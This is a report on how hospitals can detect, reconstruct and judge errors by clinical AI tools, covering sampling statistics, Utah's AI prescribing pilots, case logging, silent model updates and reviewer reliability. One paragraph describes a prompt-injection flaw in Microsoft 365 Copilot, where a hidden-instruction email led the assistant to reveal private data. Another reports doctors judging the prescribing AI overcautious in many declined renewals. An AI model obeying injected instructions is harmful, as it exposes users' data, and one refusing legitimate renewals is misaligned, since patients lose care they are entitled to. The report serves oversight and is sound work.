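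In practice, the hospital would not know that the judge caught 90 per cent of failures unless it looked for failures among the outputs that the judge had passed. The judge may also make the same mistakes as the tool it checks, particularly if both rely on the same faulty record. For example, if a pill bottle is wrongly marked "daily" and the judge has no other information, it would probably not flag a daily dose as an error.

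An independent source of information makes a flag more useful. Doctronic's system asks the patient for a photograph of the bottle or label, then compares it with the records of Surescripts, a network that holds prescription data. If the dose or schedule differs, the case goes to a human clinician. This comparison could catch a wrong label that a second reading of the same photograph would miss. The company has also reduced the risk by limiting the system to a list of fewer than 200 drugs, which doesn't include methotrexate.

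### How many random cases are enough

Random samples can reveal unsuspected kinds of failure because the choice of cases doesn't depend on a person or software noticing a problem. The drawback is that most of the cases will be fine.

If a proportion *p* of a tool's outputs are failures, an output chosen at random is sound with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* outputs in a random sample are sound with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table gives this chance for three failure rates and three sample sizes.

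| Failure rate | 59 cases | 300 cases | 3,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% | 26% | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 45% | 95% | over 99% |
| 5 in 100 | 95% | over 99% | over 99% |

If an AI system failed once per 1,000 outputs, a team that reviewed 300 random cases would have about a one in four chance of seeing any failure. It would need to review about 3,000 cases for a 95 per cent chance. At ten minutes per case, the shortest slot in a typical surgical conference, that would take 500 hours. If the team instead sampled from flagged outputs, and 5 per cent of those were failures, 59 cases would give the same 95 per cent chance and take about ten hours.

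The same formula shows what a team can conclude when it finds no failures. The usual approach is to find the highest failure rate that would still leave a 5 per cent chance of a clean sample, by solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 cases without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100.

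These calculations assume that the sample is random, that the cases are independent, and that reviewers recognise every failure they see. Real samples often don't meet these assumptions. Thirty outputs about the same patient may all contain the same error, so they provide much less information than 30 outputs about different patients. If reviewers recognise only four out of five failures, a team needs about 3,750 cases instead of 3,000.

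A change to the model also weakens the evidence. A clean sample of 3,000 outputs from last month's version provides little evidence about a new version that handles missing information differently, so the team may have to start counting again. If the developer updates the model every few weeks, a small hospital may never review enough cases to conclude much about any one version. Hospitals that use the same version could reach a large enough sample sooner by pooling their cases.

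A team can also draw more of its random sample from cases where a mistake would do the most damage. An error involving a blood thinner is probably more dangerous than one involving a vitamin supplement, even if both are equally common. The team could review a larger share of the blood thinner cases, as long as it kept the two groups separate when estimating the overall failure rate.

### Combining flagged and unflagged cases

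The same method works for combining flags with random samples. Suppose a tool produces 10,000 outputs in a month and the software flags 500 of them. The team randomly picks 100 of the flagged outputs and 190 of the 9,500 unflagged ones.

| | Outputs | Reviewed | Failures found | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 100 | 10 | 50 |
| Unflagged | 9,500 | 190 | 1 | 50 |
| Total | 10,000 | 290 | 11 | 100 |

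Ten per cent of the flagged cases reviewed were failures, which suggests 50 failures among all 500 flagged cases. The team found only one failure among the unflagged cases it reviewed, but each of those cases represents 50 outputs, so that also suggests 50. The estimated total is 100 failures, or 1 per cent of all outputs, and the flags missed half of these failures.

Pooling the cases before working out the rate would greatly overstate the number of failures, because the team deliberately reviewed a larger share of the suspicious outputs. Eleven failures in 290 cases is 3.8 per cent, which would suggest about 380 failures in the month. It would also be a mistake to review the 100 most alarming flagged cases and treat them as typical of all 500.

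Half of the estimate comes from a single case. If the team had missed that case, it would have estimated 50 failures instead of 100, and if it had found one more like it, it would have estimated 150. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 25 to 88 for the flagged failures and from about 1 to about 275 for the unflagged ones. The team can therefore estimate fairly well how many failures its flags catch, but it has little idea how many they miss.

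Reviewing more random cases would narrow the interval. If the team reviewed 950 unflagged outputs and found five failures, the estimate would still be 50, but the interval would run from about 16 to 116. At ten minutes a case, the additional reviews would take nearly 130 hours. A hospital could reasonably spread them over several months, as long as the tool and the flags stayed the same.

Staff reports need separate treatment because they aren't a random sample. The team can review every serious report for its lessons but should leave it out of the estimate unless the same case also turns up in the random sample. If a nurse reports a dangerous output that had no flag, the team can ask why the flags missed it and look for similar outputs. Reviewers can do the same when they find an unflagged failure in the random sample.

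### Scheduled reviews in Utah

Utah has put several medical AI systems on a fixed schedule of expert review. The state temporarily relaxes some rules so that companies can test their products, and in return the companies agree to let doctors check the results. Doctronic's pilot began in January 2026 and covers renewals of common prescriptions. A second company, Legion, has permission to renew psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants, under conditions that the Utah Department of Commerce has summarised. A third, Nolla Health, issues new prescriptions for acne creams and similar treatments (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026).

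All three start with a doctor approving every prescription. The AI then issues prescriptions by itself and a doctor checks every one afterwards. Finally, doctors review only a sample.

| Company | Doctor approves each one first | Doctor checks each one afterwards | Doctor checks a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5 to 10% a month |
| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly |
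| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | 500 patients, reviewed daily | Weekly |

By the rule of three, if doctors found no failures in 250 cases, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.2 per cent. Finding none in 1,000 cases would lower that limit to 0.3 per cent. For Nolla's 100 and 500 patients, the limits would be 3 and 0.6 per cent. Such failure rates may be acceptable for a cream but would be worrying for a heart drug.

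To pass, Legion also needs doctors to agree with the AI in more than 98 per cent of the first 250 requests and more than 99 per cent of the next 1,000. This allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. A system with a true disagreement rate of 3 per cent would have about a one in eight chance of passing the first group, but almost no chance of passing the second. The second group is therefore the more demanding test, but its prescriptions have already gone out by the time doctors review them.

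Doctronic's agreement lists what the company must measure in its case reviews but sets no pass marks. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the results of the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and sent the other 28 per cent to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals. Where the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case, and one or the other approved the renewal in 97 per cent of cases.

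The 97 per cent figure is biased in the AI's favour, because only the renewals that the first doctor questioned got a second review, and a second doctor might have objected to some that the first accepted. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they relied on information that the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, they might have had no way of knowing. The American College of Physicians raised a related concern when it objected to renewals that no doctor reviews at the time of the request, arguing that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

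Doctors also reviewed the cases in which the AI had declined to renew a prescription, and thought it had been too cautious in 31 per cent of them, or about 9 per cent of all requests. A review of approved renewals alone would have missed this. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes state officials as saying that for a new system "overcaution is appropriate and welcome". One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. If it does, the existing reviews will be less useful for judging the riskier requests that the tuned system would approve.

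According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello, a health policy researcher at Stanford, is concerned that once a customer has accepted an AI system, the vendor may be able to change it substantially without the scrutiny it faced at the start. A review schedule based on the number of patients does not address this unless a major update sends the system back to an earlier stage.

So far, the reviews have found no serious harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states that after about three months, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic had rated the risk in the disagreements as minor to moderate at most. This is mildly reassuring, but a doctor still had to authorise every prescription, so it is weak evidence of what would happen without that check. Later, State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*,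 a presentation to the medical licensing board, listed several changes to the pilot, including removing one drug from the permitted list and adding an outside check of the company's data.

The final stage will need the most care. Suppose Doctronic's system handled 1,000 renewals a month and failed in one. A 10 per cent sample would have about a 10 per cent chance of including a failure in a given month, and about a 70 per cent chance over a year. A 5 per cent sample would have about a 5 per cent chance each month. The number of cases reviewed matters much more than the percentage, so a fixed percentage gives weak evidence when the system is little used and may require more reviews than necessary when it is busy.

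It is also unclear how many cases doctors will check in the middle stage. The signed agreement requires them to check every decision for the next 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10 per cent of cases. If that meant 100 cases instead of 1,000, finding no failures would rule out only failure rates above about 3 per cent, compared with about 0.3 per cent for a full review.

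How soon doctors review a case also matters. Nolla's daily reviews could stop a patient from using the wrong cream for more than about a day. Doctronic renews prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, so by the time a monthly review finds a mistake, the patient may have been taking the wrong drug for weeks. Reviewing a sample can still prevent the same mistake in later patients, but it offers little protection to the patients in the sample and none to those outside it.

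### Whether continuous monitoring should come first

One objection to case review is that it is too slow for AI. A surgeon performs a few operations a day, whereas a tool may produce thousands of outputs between monthly meetings. If 1 per cent of 10,000 monthly outputs are failures, about 100 will have occurred by the time a committee discusses one of them. On this view, hospitals should spend their money on software that monitors the tool continuously and stops it when something changes, and leave detailed reviews for later.

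Continuous monitoring is better at spotting some problems. Suppose that clinicians normally override 5 per cent of a tool's recommendations, and that after an update they start to override 6 per cent. In a month with 10,000 outputs, that is 600 overrides instead of 500. Chance would usually move the number by only about 20, so the change would stand out, perhaps within a week or two. A team that reviewed 100 random cases a month would expect to see only one more override than usual, and would almost certainly disregard it.

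But the hospital could not tell from the extra overrides alone what had gone wrong, which is the limit of monitoring that Mui and colleagues pointed out. The update may have made the tool worse or made correct recommendations harder to read, or the hospital may have started using the tool for a new group of patients. Someone has to read several of the overridden cases to find out. Otherwise the hospital could switch off a sound tool because of a badly designed screen, or ask the developer to retrain a model that was working properly.

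Monitoring also depends on expert review, because software can count overrides but not failures that nobody has identified. To track the true failure rate, experts have to judge a sample of outputs. A second AI can take over some of that work, but only after someone has checked its judgements against the experts'. A hospital that put off case review until its monitoring was complete would therefore have no good way to tell whether the monitoring worked.

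Case review also doesn't have to wait for a monthly meeting. Nolla's doctors are due to review cases daily, and Doctronic's agreement combines constant automated checks with slower reviews by doctors. The objection is right about urgent dangers, where a hospital should be able to act before it knows the cause. Joyce and colleagues recommend that hospitals plan how to pause or withdraw a tool in an emergency. For example, a sudden rise in overrides of a drug-dosing tool would be a good reason to pause it that afternoon and start reading the overridden cases the next morning.

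## Reconstructing what happened in a case

Once a hospital has chosen a case, its reviewers must establish what the AI system received, what it produced and what people did next. The patient's notes rarely contain all of this, and a vendor may delete its records within weeks. In the AI Morbidity and Mortality framework that Mui and colleagues propose, staff therefore preserve the evidence before anyone discusses what went wrong.

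### The five steps of a review

The framework applies to AI tools that clinicians use within a health care institution. It excludes patients who consult a chatbot at home, but covers a doctor who pastes a patient's details into a chatbot that the hospital never approved. Reviewers would treat the doctor's use of the chatbot as a failure of governance as well as a possible model error, since nobody had tested the tool or arranged to log its outputs. A case also qualifies if the AI's contribution is uncertain but plausible.

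A review starts when a clinician's report, an audit or routine monitoring reveals an error or near miss. Someone completes a standard intake form, and staff then save the evidence, including the request, the output, the version of the tool, what the screen showed and any logs. A group of experts from several disciplines reconstructs and classifies the event, with help from pharmacists or specialists if necessary. Finally, the group assigns corrective actions and follows them up.

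Mui and colleagues want this group to be independent of the AI's developers and of the hospital's dealings with vendors. It would report to the committee responsible for patient safety or quality and have explicit authority to assign corrective actions.

Duke Health, a hospital network in North Carolina, already does something similar within its ordinary safety reviews. According to Joyce and colleagues, when a report involves AI, a clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI governance team join the review. They work with two people already accountable for the tool, one for its clinical use and one for the model. The reviewer then records the root cause, the severity and the steps taken, using the same system as for other safety reports.

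### What clinicians record and what investigators recover

A doctor in the middle of a clinic can't be expected to find out a model's settings. The clinician's form therefore has twelve fields that need no technical knowledge, such as the request, the output, the answer a safe tool would have given and the harm that could have followed. Investigators complete ten more fields, including the tool's exact version and configuration, the origin of the source data, whether the hospital had approved this use of the tool, and whether existing monitoring should have detected the error.

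Mui and colleagues complete the clinician's form for each of their five constructed cases but don't complete the investigator's fields for any of them. The table shows what both might contain in the methotrexate case.

| | On the clinician's form | For the investigator to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Woman of 54 with rheumatoid arthritis, new to the clinic, normal blood count and liver tests | How often she had actually been taking the drug |
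| Records | Methotrexate 10 mg, no frequency | Whether the frequency was missing at the old clinic or disappeared in the transfer |
| Request | Refill 10 mg daily, as printed on the bottle | Whether the doctor typed this or software filled it in |
| Tool | Claude Opus 4.7 | Exact version, settings and system prompt |
| Output | Refill 10 mg daily, routine monitoring, blood tests in six weeks | How the advice looked on the screen |
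| Safeguards | None mentioned | Whether a pharmacist or dosing software should have stopped the refill |

The system prompt is a standing instruction that the model receives with each request. Users often can't see it, but Mui and colleagues published theirs. It included an instruction to name any missing information that a recommendation depended on and explain how that information would change the advice. The model failed to do this for the missing frequency. Reviewers who couldn't see the system prompt might agree to add an instruction that the model already had.

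When investigators can't find everything, the review should still go ahead and list the gaps as limitations. A gap may also be a finding, since a hospital that can't tell which version of a tool its doctors used should correct that. An inventory helps identify the version, and Joyce and colleagues report that many health systems keep one listing each AI tool's version, owner and known risks.

### Tool-in-loop attribution

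Tool-in-loop attribution locates where risk entered along the path from input data, through the AI output and the user, to the outcome. Without it, a review could easily turn into an argument over whether to blame the tool or the doctor. Several people and systems may have contributed, and each contribution suggests a different place to make a change.

In the methotrexate case, the incomplete records and the label on the bottle created the risk before anyone used the AI. The doctor's request then repeated the label's wrong frequency. The model recommended the refill, although the gap in the records and the well-known danger of daily doses were both reasons not to.

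At 10 milligrams a day, the woman would take 70 milligrams a week, seven times the weekly dose of 10 milligrams. By the blood tests the model suggested for six weeks later, she would have taken 420 milligrams instead of 60.

The constructed case ends with the model's recommendation, so different outcomes are possible. If a pharmacist had queried the prescription, the hospital would have had a near miss. If the doctor had signed it without checking and the pharmacy had no rule about methotrexate, the patient could have died. The model's error would be the same in both versions, but reviewers would learn different things about the hospital's safeguards.

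One drawback of a long list of contributors is that everyone can avoid responsibility. A hospital might fix the records transfer, which it controls, and never press the vendor about the model. Mui and colleagues say that a review should be free of blame but not of accountability, which is why each action has an owner. It would also help to ask of each contributor whether the error would still have gone through if that part had worked. In the methotrexate case, fixing any one contributor could have prevented the error, so the hospital has good reason to pursue them all.

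### The four-part classification

Reviewers then classify the event under four headings. The trigger is the condition that exposed the weakness, and the mechanism is the process that produced the risk. The clinical pathway is the effect on care, and the corrective action is what the hospital decides to do. The table applies these headings to the methotrexate case and to another constructed case, in which a model recommended a common antibiotic to a patient taking warfarin, a blood thinner.

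| | Methotrexate refill | Antibiotic with warfarin |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Incomplete medication history and a bottle that said "daily" | Choosing an antibiotic for an older patient on warfarin |
| Mechanism | Model deferred to the bottle and missed the danger of daily doses | Model missed an interaction that strengthens warfarin |
| Clinical pathway | Unsafe refill advice, with a risk of severe poisoning | Unsafe antibiotic advice, with a risk of bleeding |
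| Corrective action | Automatic frequency check, pharmacist review of high-risk refills | Automatic interaction check, pharmacist review of high-risk combinations |

The headings let a hospital compare cases that look unrelated. Fifty errors might involve fifty different drugs, but if incomplete records triggered twenty of them, the hospital would know to start with its records. Mui and colleagues expect the categories to change as hospitals review more cases. They suggest that reviewers first describe each case freely, then look for recurring triggers and mechanisms.

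The mechanism is the hardest part to establish because reviewers usually have to guess it from the output, and even a plausible guess needs testing. The model may have deferred to the bottle, or it may have missed the danger of daily doses. To tell these apart, reviewers could ask the same version of the model how often patients with arthritis should take methotrexate. If it answers "weekly", it had the relevant knowledge but failed to apply it when it approved the daily refill. Reviewers could also remove the bottle from the request and see whether the model asks about the frequency.

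### How well the classification has been tested

Two clinicians, Basu and Mui, classified all five constructed cases under the four headings and agreed on all 20 classifications. This is only weak evidence that the scheme is reliable, because both co-wrote the paper and had helped develop the framework. Reviewers who had only read the instructions might well agree less often.

None of the cases was a real incident, and they were also easier than real ones. Each form already included an explanation of what the AI had done wrong, so the raters did not have to work it out from conflicting accounts or incomplete logs.

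Mui and colleagues also don't explain how closely two classifications had to match to count as agreement, and the classifications are phrases rather than choices from a fixed list. This makes it impossible to calculate inter-rater reliability, the extent to which independent reviewers agree beyond chance.

The sample is also tiny. Four classifications of the same case are not independent, so the effective sample size is closer to five than to 20. Two reviewers who fully agreed on 55 per cent of cases in the long run would have about a 5 per cent chance of agreeing on all five. Mui and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme needs testing with other reviewers, hospitals and tools. The most useful test would probably be to give outside reviewers the incomplete files of real incidents.

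### Why a rerun may not reproduce the failure

Suppose the reviewers enter the methotrexate request again, and this time the model's response includes a question about how often the patient takes the drug. The doctor could have misremembered the first answer, or the vendor could have fixed the fault. The difference could also be due to chance, an unannounced update or a change in the patient's record.

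Chance plays a part because a language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The model gives every possible token a score, converts the scores into probabilities and usually picks a token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much the choice varies. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the formula. If token *i* has the score *z*ᵢ, its probability at temperature *T* is

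P(*i*, *T*) = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where the sum covers all possible tokens.

Suppose that a model ran at temperature 1 in the original case and, at the crucial point, had a 30 per cent chance of writing "daily" and a 70 per cent chance of writing "weekly". At temperature 0.5, the chance of "daily" falls to about 16 per cent. At temperature 0, the model picks the most likely token, so it writes "weekly". An investigator who chose temperature 0 to get a stable answer would miss the erroneous "daily", which the model writes 30 per cent of the time at the original setting.

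Reviewers should use the original settings and repeat the request many times. If a model fails one time in ten, there is about a 35 per cent chance that none of ten reruns will fail.

Models differ in how often they change their answers. In *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025) put four difficult hospital decisions to six AI tools, five times each. When asked whether to restart a blood thinner after a bleeding ulcer, two of the tools changed their recommendation in two of the five runs. Only OpenEvidence, a specialised medical tool, was consistent on all four decisions. In *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, three runs agreed completely with one another for 61 of 90 combinations of a cancer case and a treatment guideline.

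Newer models seem more consistent. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) ran each of its cases ten times on each of 12 models at temperature 1. Eleven of the models made the same decision all ten times in at least half of the cases. A systematic error in such a model should be fairly easy to reproduce if reviewers have the right version and the original request.

Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't guarantee identical answers either. Providers process requests from many users together in batches. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly affects the total, and the size of the batch can change that order. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, the output may therefore depend on which other requests arrive at the same time. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these fluctuations hardly affect tokens with a probability near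 0 or 1, but significantly affect those between 0.2 and 0.8. The fluctuations are therefore most likely to change a recommendation when the model gives similar probabilities to different options.

Engineers can remove this variation. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the company Thinking Machines Lab obtained identical outputs from a small model in 1,000 consecutive runs, but the system handled about 60 per cent less work in the same time. A vendor would also have to run the tool this way from the start, because switching after an incident would make reruns match one another but not necessarily the original output.

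### Silent updates and changed records

The model may have changed since the incident. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine gave their models dated or numbered names, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request was the one described in its safety documents. Some names are aliases that point to whichever version is current. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. A hospital log that contained only this name would not show which release was used.

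Providers can also change a system without giving it a new name. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 access points to models from 10 providers for more than four months. Every hour they sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens in the reply. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 of the access points, but none at OpenAI's 19. When they asked four providers about earlier changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details. Some of the suspected changes may have been to the hardware or software running a model rather than to the model itself, but such changes can alter outputs too.

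The average was 0.86 changes per access point per year. At that rate, the chance of a change in the month between an error and its review meeting would be about 7 per cent. This estimate excludes any changes that a medical vendor makes to its own system prompt or data sources.

A vendor could run the test all the time for about 14 cents a year per access point, at one model's prices. It works only where the provider reveals token probabilities, which 23 per cent of the access points on one large marketplace did. If the test detects a change, reviewers should be careful about comparing a rerun with the original, but they can't use the test to find out what has changed.

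Patient records change as well. Once a pharmacist corrects the methotrexate entry to "weekly", a tool that reads the record will get the right frequency when it is rerun, and the result will look reassuring. To test what happened, reviewers need the record as it stood when the doctor made the request.

*Diagnostic Performance and Workup Efficiency of Large Language Models in Secondary Hypertension* gave the models each case once, in February 2026. The researchers later decided not to repeat the test because they could not have distinguished the effects of model updates from random variation. A hospital that investigates a case several months later would face the same difficulty.

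### What to log at the time

Hospitals can avoid much of this uncertainty by recording each use of an AI tool as it happens. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, propose a standard record called MedLog with nine fields:

- a header with the time and an identifying number
- the model and its version
- the person or software that made the request
- the patient or other subject
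- the inputs
- intermediate material, such as documents the tool retrieved
- the output that the user received
- what happened afterwards
- any feedback from the user

The system writes the first part of the record when the request begins, so some evidence survives even if the model fails to answer. It can add the outcome weeks later. In the methotrexate case, reviewers would see in the inputs that the frequency was missing, along with the text from the bottle, and would learn from the model field which version to rerun.

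In a trial, an intensive care unit in Bern used a model to warn of circulatory failure. Among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours, Noori and colleagues found that the model's average risk estimate fell from 0.18 when the latest blood test was under two hours old to 0.01 when it was over 22 hours old. A doctor could easily have mistaken a low score caused by old data for a sign of recovery. Tests before the launch had suggested that the effect was minor, but the researchers could see its true size because the log stored the model's inputs as well as its scores.

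The amount of data can be a problem. The Bern trial produced nearly 224,000 records for 212 patients, or more than 1,000 each. MedLog therefore allows hospitals to keep a short record of every use and a detailed one for only a sample. But case reviewers need the details of one particular event, which a random sample probably won't include. A sensible compromise would be to keep full records for dangerous drugs and other high-risk uses, and to save everything related to a case as soon as someone reports it.

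Logs also need to cover whatever else influenced the output. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what investigators need when an AI agent (a system that can take actions such as sending emails) causes harm. The list includes the prompts and outputs, the temperature setting, any random seed (a number that fixes the sequence of random choices), a history of changes to the system, and a record of the agent's tool use. It also includes any reasoning the model wrote out before answering, although this doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer.

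How long logs are kept matters as much as what they contain. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic normally stored inputs and outputs for 30 days, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers opt for no storage. With a 30-day limit, the logs could be deleted before a monthly meeting selected the case. A hospital that opts for no storage to protect patients' privacy would need to keep its own logs to review cases.

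### What reviewers can conclude without logs

Even without logs, a review of the methotrexate case could establish from the old records, the bottle and the new prescription that the frequency was missing, that the label was wrong and that the clinic's own checks had failed to stop a dangerous refill. Those findings would justify a pharmacist's check on methotrexate, which the hospital could introduce without knowing the model's version.

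The reviewers could say much less about the model. If the doctor had not saved the output, they couldn't tell whether the model had recommended a daily dose or given an ambiguous answer that the doctor misread. They also couldn't tell whether the model would repeat the error for the next patient, or whether a later update had removed it. An honest report would describe the AI's role as probable or unknown and list better logging among the corrective actions.

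A security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, shows how much an outside investigator can learn from public information. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data. Ezell and colleagues could identify the email as a cause and infer that the filters had missed it. But without the logs, they couldn't tell whether the model had misidentified the hidden instructions as the user's or had identified them as foreign and followed them anyway. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw, but outsiders would need to know which of these happened to judge whether the fix deals with the real cause.

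### When the vendor holds the evidence

A hospital can record some of the evidence without the vendor's help. Noori and colleagues suggest placing the log at a gateway, a point in the hospital's network through which requests to the model pass. This should capture the request and the reply. But if the vendor adds a system prompt or retrieves documents on its own servers, the log will not include them.

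The hospital depends on its contract for the rest. In Epstein Becker Green's *Alaap B. Shah Featured in PYMNTS on Building Defensible AI Governance*, Shah, a lawyer who advises hospitals, warns that developers often hold the logs a hospital would need to explain a failure. Medical Economics (2026) reports that many medical practices sign AI contracts without clear answers about what happens after an error or what they have to document.

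Lawyers already recommend some useful contract terms. Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care AI Vendor Agreements Checklist* (2025) includes access to performance data, openness about updates and retraining, audit rights, and customer approval of significant changes to the algorithm. Morgan Lewis' *Terms and Conditions May Apply* (2026) advises hospitals to set retention schedules and require vendors to delete or return patient data. Deletion protects privacy but can destroy the evidence for a review, so the contract should suspend deletion once the hospital reports a case.

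Performance data and a general right to audit would not be enough to reconstruct a single event. A hospital that wants to review individual cases would need more specific terms, such as these:

| Contract term | Use in a review |
|---|---|
| The vendor supplies the full request, output, version and settings within a few days | Shows what the model received and produced |
| The vendor stops deleting data about a case once the hospital reports it | Keeps the evidence until the review is over |
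| The vendor announces changes to the model, system prompt and data sources | Shows whether the tool has changed since the event |
| The old version stays available for a fixed period after an update | Lets reviewers rerun the case |
| The hospital may test the tool for safety purposes | Prevents disputes over whether reruns are allowed |

The permission to test is worth having because Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers restricted benchmarking or had broad rules against competing uses that might cover it. Most of these rules target competitors, so a hospital that reran its own case would probably be safe. But Cohere explicitly prohibited benchmarking, and a cautious hospital lawyer might advise against a large series of reruns.

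Some vendors could not meet all these terms, because they build their products on another company's model. If that company retires the old version, the vendor may be unable to rerun it, though another host may still offer it for a while. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, for example, but Amazon's cloud service listed it until September. A rerun on another host would be better than none, but the answers might not match the originals. Abraham and Bucknall found that hosts can differ in their content filters and in the numerical precision at which they run a model.

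A hospital can avoid most of these problems by running a model on its own computers. *A review for navigating the trade-offs*, which compares open and proprietary models for extracting medical information, recommends doing this, as well as locking the version and logging every prompt. The hospital could then keep an exact copy of the model for as long as it liked. However, it would need staff to maintain the system and would have to investigate and correct the model's failures itself.

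## Judging whether the AI was wrong

Reviewers of the methotrexate case can check a drug reference to settle whether the AI was wrong. Other cases are harder to judge. Suppose an AI system advises a doctor to send home a patient with chest pain, and the patient has a heart attack two days later. The advice may have been bad, or it may have been reasonable and the patient unlucky. Researchers have tested how well doctors answer the similar question of whether better care would have prevented a death.

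### How far doctors agree about preventable deaths

Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, asked 67 experienced doctors to review the notes of 3,400 patients who had died in English hospitals. The doctors had a day's training, a standard form and an expert to consult. They judged that 3.6 per cent of the deaths were probably avoidable. For 486 of the cases, a second doctor reviewed the notes too, so that the researchers could measure inter-rater reliability. The usual measure for yes-or-no judgements is kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

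κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if reviewers always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than by chance. In the English study it was 0.45, which Hogan and colleagues called moderate.

Simple percentage agreement would have looked much better. Two reviewers who each called 3.6 per cent of deaths avoidable would agree about 93 per cent of the time by chance, since both would call nearly every death unavoidable. With a kappa of 0.45, they would agree about 96 per cent of the time, but when one called a death avoidable, the other would agree only about 47 per cent of the time. Similarly, a vendor could truthfully report that two doctors agreed on 96 per cent of its tool's outputs, even if they often disagreed about which ones were failures.

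Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2016) measured reliability differently in *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals*, as the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between cases. The reliability of a single review was 0.27 in Britain and 0.23 in the United States, so about three quarters of the variation was noise. Differences between harsh and lenient reviewers made up only 14 to 17 per cent of the variation on the five-point scale. Most of the remaining noise came from reviewers who reacted differently to the same case or were inconsistent themselves. A hospital therefore couldn't make ratings reliable just by adjusting for how harsh each reviewer was.

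The American reviews came from Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer's study of 111 deaths in veterans' hospitals. According to California Healthline's *JAMA Study Refutes IOM Report Estimates of Medical Errors*, the reviewers thought that optimal care could have prevented 22.7 per cent of the deaths, but that only 6 per cent were "probably or definitely preventable". A committee reviewing an AI system might likewise count several times as many failures if it asked whether a better answer could have helped than if it asked whether a better answer probably would have helped.

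Inconsistency among reviewers also inflates the count of preventable deaths. In both countries, reviewers judged the death probably or definitely preventable in about 9 per cent of individual reviews. After allowing for the inconsistency, Manaseki-Holland and colleagues estimated that a typical reviewer would judge fewer than 1 per cent of deaths that way. Few deaths came near the threshold, so most judgements above it came from reviewers who took an unusually severe view of the case. A hospital that counted AI failures from single reviews could overcount them for the same reason.

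Doctors agree more about what happened than about whether anyone could have prevented it. In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, a committee that reviewed the same deaths twice had good reliability on whether care had harmed the patient, but only fair reliability on whether the harm was preventable. *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* reported a reliability of 0.14 for a single rating of preventability. About 80 per cent of those ratings were zero, which left few differences between cases for reviewers to agree about. Reviewers of AI cases should probably record what was wrong with the output separately from what it might have done to the patient, because they are likely to agree more about the output.

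### How the outcome changes the verdict

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge a decision more harshly, or its result as more foreseeable, after learning the outcome. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) measured it in 191 Dutch doctors, mostly emergency physicians, in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome*. Each doctor read the same descriptions of care in four short cases, but a random third learned that the patient had done badly, a third learned that the patient had done well, and a third were not told the outcome. For three of the cases, the table gives the share of doctors who called the care adequate.

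| Case and intended quality of care | Bad outcome | No outcome given | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain, good | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Injury, below average | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain, poor | 5% | 8% | 24% |

In the abdominal pain case, a bad outcome halved the share of doctors who approved of good care. It also seemed more predictable to doctors who knew about it, who put its chance at 32 per cent, compared with 15 per cent among those who did not know the outcome. In the chest pain case, a bad outcome made little difference because hardly anyone approved of the care anyway, but a good outcome tripled approval. The fourth case, a headache with excellent care, showed no effect. Plaum and colleagues suggest that doctors recognised its bad outcome as rare bad luck.

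For AI, the chest pain result may matter as much as the abdominal pain result. Reviewers who start from a harmful outcome may condemn reasonable advice, and reviewers of a near miss may excuse dangerous advice because a pharmacist happened to catch it.

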